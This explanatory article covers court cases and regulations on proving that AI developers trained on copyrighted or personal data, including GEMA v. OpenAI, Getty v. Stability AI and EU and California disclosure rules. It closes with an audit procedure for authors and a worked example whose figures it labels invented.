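GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich, LG München I, ruled mostly in GEMA's favor. According to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), nobody disputed that the lyrics were in OpenAI's training data. GEMA therefore used the outputs to prove that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics, rather than to prove that they had been trained on them.

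Using several accounts, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT short questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and then asked for the chorus or a verse. For some tests, they used custom agents with web search turned off and instructions describing the agent as an expert on song lyrics.

OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked the outputs by trying their prompts many times and by assigning the expert role. It also argued that the outputs were hallucinations because nearly all of them differed from the real lyrics. To show how a user can steer a model, OpenAI submitted a riddle with 13 small tasks, such as giving another word for "without breath" or writing 6 times 6 as a number. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs.

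The court thought the riddle helped GEMA's case, because GEMA's questions were nothing like it. This seems right, since the riddle supplied the lyrics almost word by word, while a song title supplies very little of them. The court also ruled out chance because the lyrics are long and complex.

The judges could find memorization by comparing the outputs with the lyrics because they already knew what was in the training data. They suggested that when the data is secret, an investigator can use perplexity and entropy to measure how certain the model is of its output. This evidence is much weaker than their brief description implies, because tests based on these measures do little better than chance in fair comparisons.

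The outputs also couldn't show where OpenAI had found the lyrics, which are on many websites. OpenAI said it had collected each one from a page that had no robots.txt file or had one that did not forbid this. It argued that having to name every source would be unreasonable. GEMA replied that most of the copies OpenAI had identified came with a reservation of rights.

The court didn't need to settle this argument. It held that the mining exception covers copies made while assembling training data, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model, because those copies are not used for further analysis. It also rejected the idea that people who put lyrics online had implicitly agreed to AI training, since they had no reason to expect it. The court had to interpret the law to decide the question of permission, because the model's repetition of the lyrics could not answer it.

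The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose how much it had used them and what it had earned, and pay damages. It dismissed a claim that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters violated their personal rights. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the higher regional court.

GEMA won again in the same court in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno admitted during the case that it had used "Forever Young" and other songs while developing its model. That ruling is not final either.

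### Watermarks in London

A court may not decide whether training was lawful even when the developer admits using some of the material. Getty sued Stability AI, whose image generator reproduced Getty's watermark. Stability admitted using some of Getty's images in training, but the High Court never ruled on that question.

The obstacle for Getty was that British copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty accepted there was no evidence that Stability AI had trained or developed the model there. A watermark in a generated picture doesn't show where the developer's computers were. Getty dropped its claims about training and outputs at the end of the trial. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge had the order state that Getty had abandoned these claims,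 so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them.

Getty won a narrow victory on trademarks because of the watermarks. Its main remaining copyright claim was that Stable Diffusion itself was an infringing copy that Stability AI had made available in Britain. The judge rejected this claim because she found that the model did not contain copies of Getty's photographs.

This looks like the opposite of the Munich ruling, but the evidence was also different. GEMA showed the court that the models output nine specific lyrics. Carlini and colleagues had shown that Stable Diffusion can store some pictures, but a claimant needs evidence about its own pictures, and a watermark shared by millions of photographs doesn't provide that.

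Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". A judge said the question could have "far-reaching ramifications for AI models", Tobitt (2025) reported for *Press Gazette*. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

### News articles in Luxembourg

An early case on generative AI at the EU's highest court may end without any finding about training. The publisher Like Company, which runs news websites in Hungary, sued Google over its chatbot, Gemini. It alleged that Google had trained Gemini's models on the publisher's articles and that the chatbot had reproduced them several times between June 2023 and May 2024.

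Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice on November 3 that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on these articles (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He presumed instead that Gemini had retrieved the articles from the web to answer users' questions. He therefore recommended rejecting the two questions about training as inadmissible (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He also concluded that retrieving and reusing articles can violate publishers' rights in some circumstances.

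Like Company might therefore win because of what the chatbot did with its articles, without proving that anyone trained a model on them. An advocate general's opinion doesn't bind the court, and the judges had yet to rule, according to EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026).

### The undecided cases in New York

The clearest evidence of training in the New York cases against OpenAI and Microsoft is that OpenAI doesn't dispute, for the purposes of its motion, having used at least one of the authors' books. The chat logs contain little copied text.

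The main dispute is about fair use, a defense in US copyright law. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft has asked for judgment in its favor on this ground. The federal government has told the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the news organizations have asked the judge not to find fair use, arguing that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles.

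On October 30, 2026, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 court filings that support its position. Rijo notes that the selection omitted a brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which had asked to file in support of neither side. The foundation considers the training behind ChatGPT probably fair, but not the chatbot's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. The legal meaning of a matching passage can therefore depend on whether it came from the model's weights or from a search.

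As of early November, the judge had not ruled on fair use, so there was no final decision to appeal. US law on training generative models remains unsettled. If the novelist proved today that an American company had trained on her book, a lawyer still couldn't tell her with confidence whether the company had infringed her copyright. The answer might also depend on how the company got the book, because a court can judge downloading a pirated copy separately from training on it.

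### When a model contains personal data

People worried about private information face a similar problem. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on when a model itself contains personal data. If it does, the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, applies to the model as well as to its training data.

The Board declined to treat all models alike. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

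- someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- a user could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators have to judge this case by case, taking into account all the methods that people are reasonably likely to use. Their evidence can include a developer's own tests for membership inference and regurgitation.

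A single output can be good evidence that a model is not anonymous, for example if a model without web access gives the private phone number of someone who isn't well known. A single correct answer is weaker evidence when the fact is easy to guess. A tester who asked for the birthdays of 365 people would expect about one correct day by luck.

A genuine phone number in a model's output doesn't show that the training was illegal, because the developer may have had a legal basis for using the number. A model's anonymity doesn't make its training legal either. A developer can collect the data illegally and still produce an anonymous model, though the GDPR generally wouldn't apply to later use of that model.

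The GDPR also lets people ask a company whether it holds data about them, what the data is and where it came from. The company normally has a month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex. A chatbot user's request should produce account details and saved conversations. It is much less likely to produce documents from the training data, because a company can refuse if it can't identify the person in its records. The person can then supply identifying details, such as an unusual name or an old email address.

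In April 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI did not adequately answer his request to know what data it had processed about him and where it came from. An incomplete reply is not evidence that a company trained on someone's data. The novelist's right of access covers information about her, such as her biography or messages, but probably not the text of her novel.

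### What developers have to disclose

The EU and California both require developers to publish information about their training data.

| | EU training summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies | To new general-purpose models since August 2025, and to older ones from August 2027 | Since January 2026, to generative systems released or substantially changed since 2022 |
| Sources | Large public datasets by name, and the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content | A high-level summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets |
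| Rights | Whether the developer licensed data, and how it respected opt-outs | Whether the data includes copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
| People's data | Whether the developer used data from its own users, and from which services | Whether the data includes personal information |
| Enforcement | Since August 2026, fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No penalty of its own |

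California's attorney general could probably enforce AB 2013 through the state's general law on unfair business practices. In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

Neither law requires a list of individual works, so an author will rarely find a particular book listed. Under the EU's template, developers have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type they used. The pirated collection Books3 contains very roughly 26 billion tokens. If a developer drew 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, Books3 would account for about 0.3% of them, so the developer could cover it with a general description.

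The list of web domains is more useful to a newspaper than to a novelist. A large news site will probably be in the top 10%, but a personal website with three sample chapters probably won't. Small developers can list even fewer domains. A missing domain therefore doesn't mean the developer left the site out of the training data.

An author would be helped most by finding the name of a dataset that someone else has indexed. After journalists identified Books3 as training data in 2023, *The Atlantic* published a tool that let authors search it for their books. If a book was in the collection, any developer that used all of Books3 had copied it. Model outputs have rarely given authors such a direct answer.

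### An audit, step by step

The order of the steps matters because the early ones are cheap and can end the investigation. A collecting society can pay for a lawsuit, but most authors need a good reason to start one.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Save every prompt and complete conversation, with the date, model version, account and settings. Include the attempts that failed. OpenAI objected in Munich that GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts repeatedly, and only a full record can show how often a prompt worked. Turn off the setting that allows training on chats first, because pasting an unpublished passage into a chatbot could put it in the next model's training data.
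2. **Exclude grounding and memory.** Turn off web search and account memory, and remove custom instructions and uploaded files. If possible, use the developer's interface for programmers, which usually leaves out the chatbot's own system prompt. If the text stops appearing, it probably didn't come from training, though the chatbot's use of it might still be unlawful.
3. **Repeat the test on fresh accounts and other models.** Use the same neutral prompt at least 100 times, at a fixed temperature where possible. Include rival models and older versions.
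4. **Check the dates.** Find out when each model's training ended and when the text first became available to anyone else.
5. **Search for other sources.** Look for the text in reviews, forums, older books, pirate sites and stories written by other models. The author should also read her publishing contract and ask her publisher about licenses, which could settle the matter before she accuses anyone.
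6. **Test extraction against matched controls.** Prompt the model with the start of a passage, then do the same with passages of similar style, length and obscurity that can't have been in its training data.
7. **Seek a search of the training data.** The developer might agree to this, but usually a court has to order it. The request should cover near-copies as well as exact ones, and post-training as well as pretraining. It should also cover records of where each file came from, when the developer got it and under what license.

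Only the last step can directly establish whether the developer had a license. Even then, finding nothing means little if the search covered only exact matches or the developer had already deleted the dataset.

### A short phrase and a long passage

Suppose the novelist recognizes two pieces of text that strangers have received: the phrase "the tide keeps no ledgers" and a 150-word description of a harbor from the middle of her book. She audits both. For the description, she gives the model the 50 words that come before it in the book. The results below are invented.

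| Test | Phrase | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Appears with search and memory off | 22 of 100 requests | 9 of 100 requests |
| Appears in a model trained before the book existed | 6 of 100 requests | Never |
| Copies found elsewhere | An older poem and dozens of AI-written stories | One pirate site |
| Matched controls that the model also produced | 2 of 20 | 0 of 40 |

The controls for the phrase are 20 equally ornate phrases from novels published after the model's training ended. The model produced two of them as often as hers, so about 10% of such phrases appear that often without training on the book they come from. Even if every model trained on her book would repeat the phrase, the result would multiply the odds that the developer used the book by at most about 10, raising a 10% chance to about 53%. This estimate is shaky because it applies a rate measured on other phrases to hers, which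 Zhang and colleagues warn against.

The older model produced the phrase before her book existed, which weakens her case further. At most, the evidence shows that the model tends to produce this phrase, probably because of its training, and that her novel is one of several possible sources. This evidence alone would give a judge little reason to order a search of the training data.

The controls for the passage come from the novelist's next book, which was published after the model's training ended. Even if none of the 40 controls produced a match, the false match rate could still be as high as 7%, so the controls aren't enough by themselves. Most of the evidence comes from the length of the match.

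She can conclude with great confidence that the developer trained the model on this passage or a near-copy of it, but not that it used the whole book. More passages from other chapters would make that likely. The copy could have come from the pirate site, from the published e-book or from somewhere her search missed.

This is enough to justify asking for the developer's records. If the records include a file from the pirate site but no license, she will have shown that the developer used her book without her or her publisher's permission. In the EU, it would then have trouble relying on the mining exception, which requires lawful access. In the US, the developer could still argue fair use.
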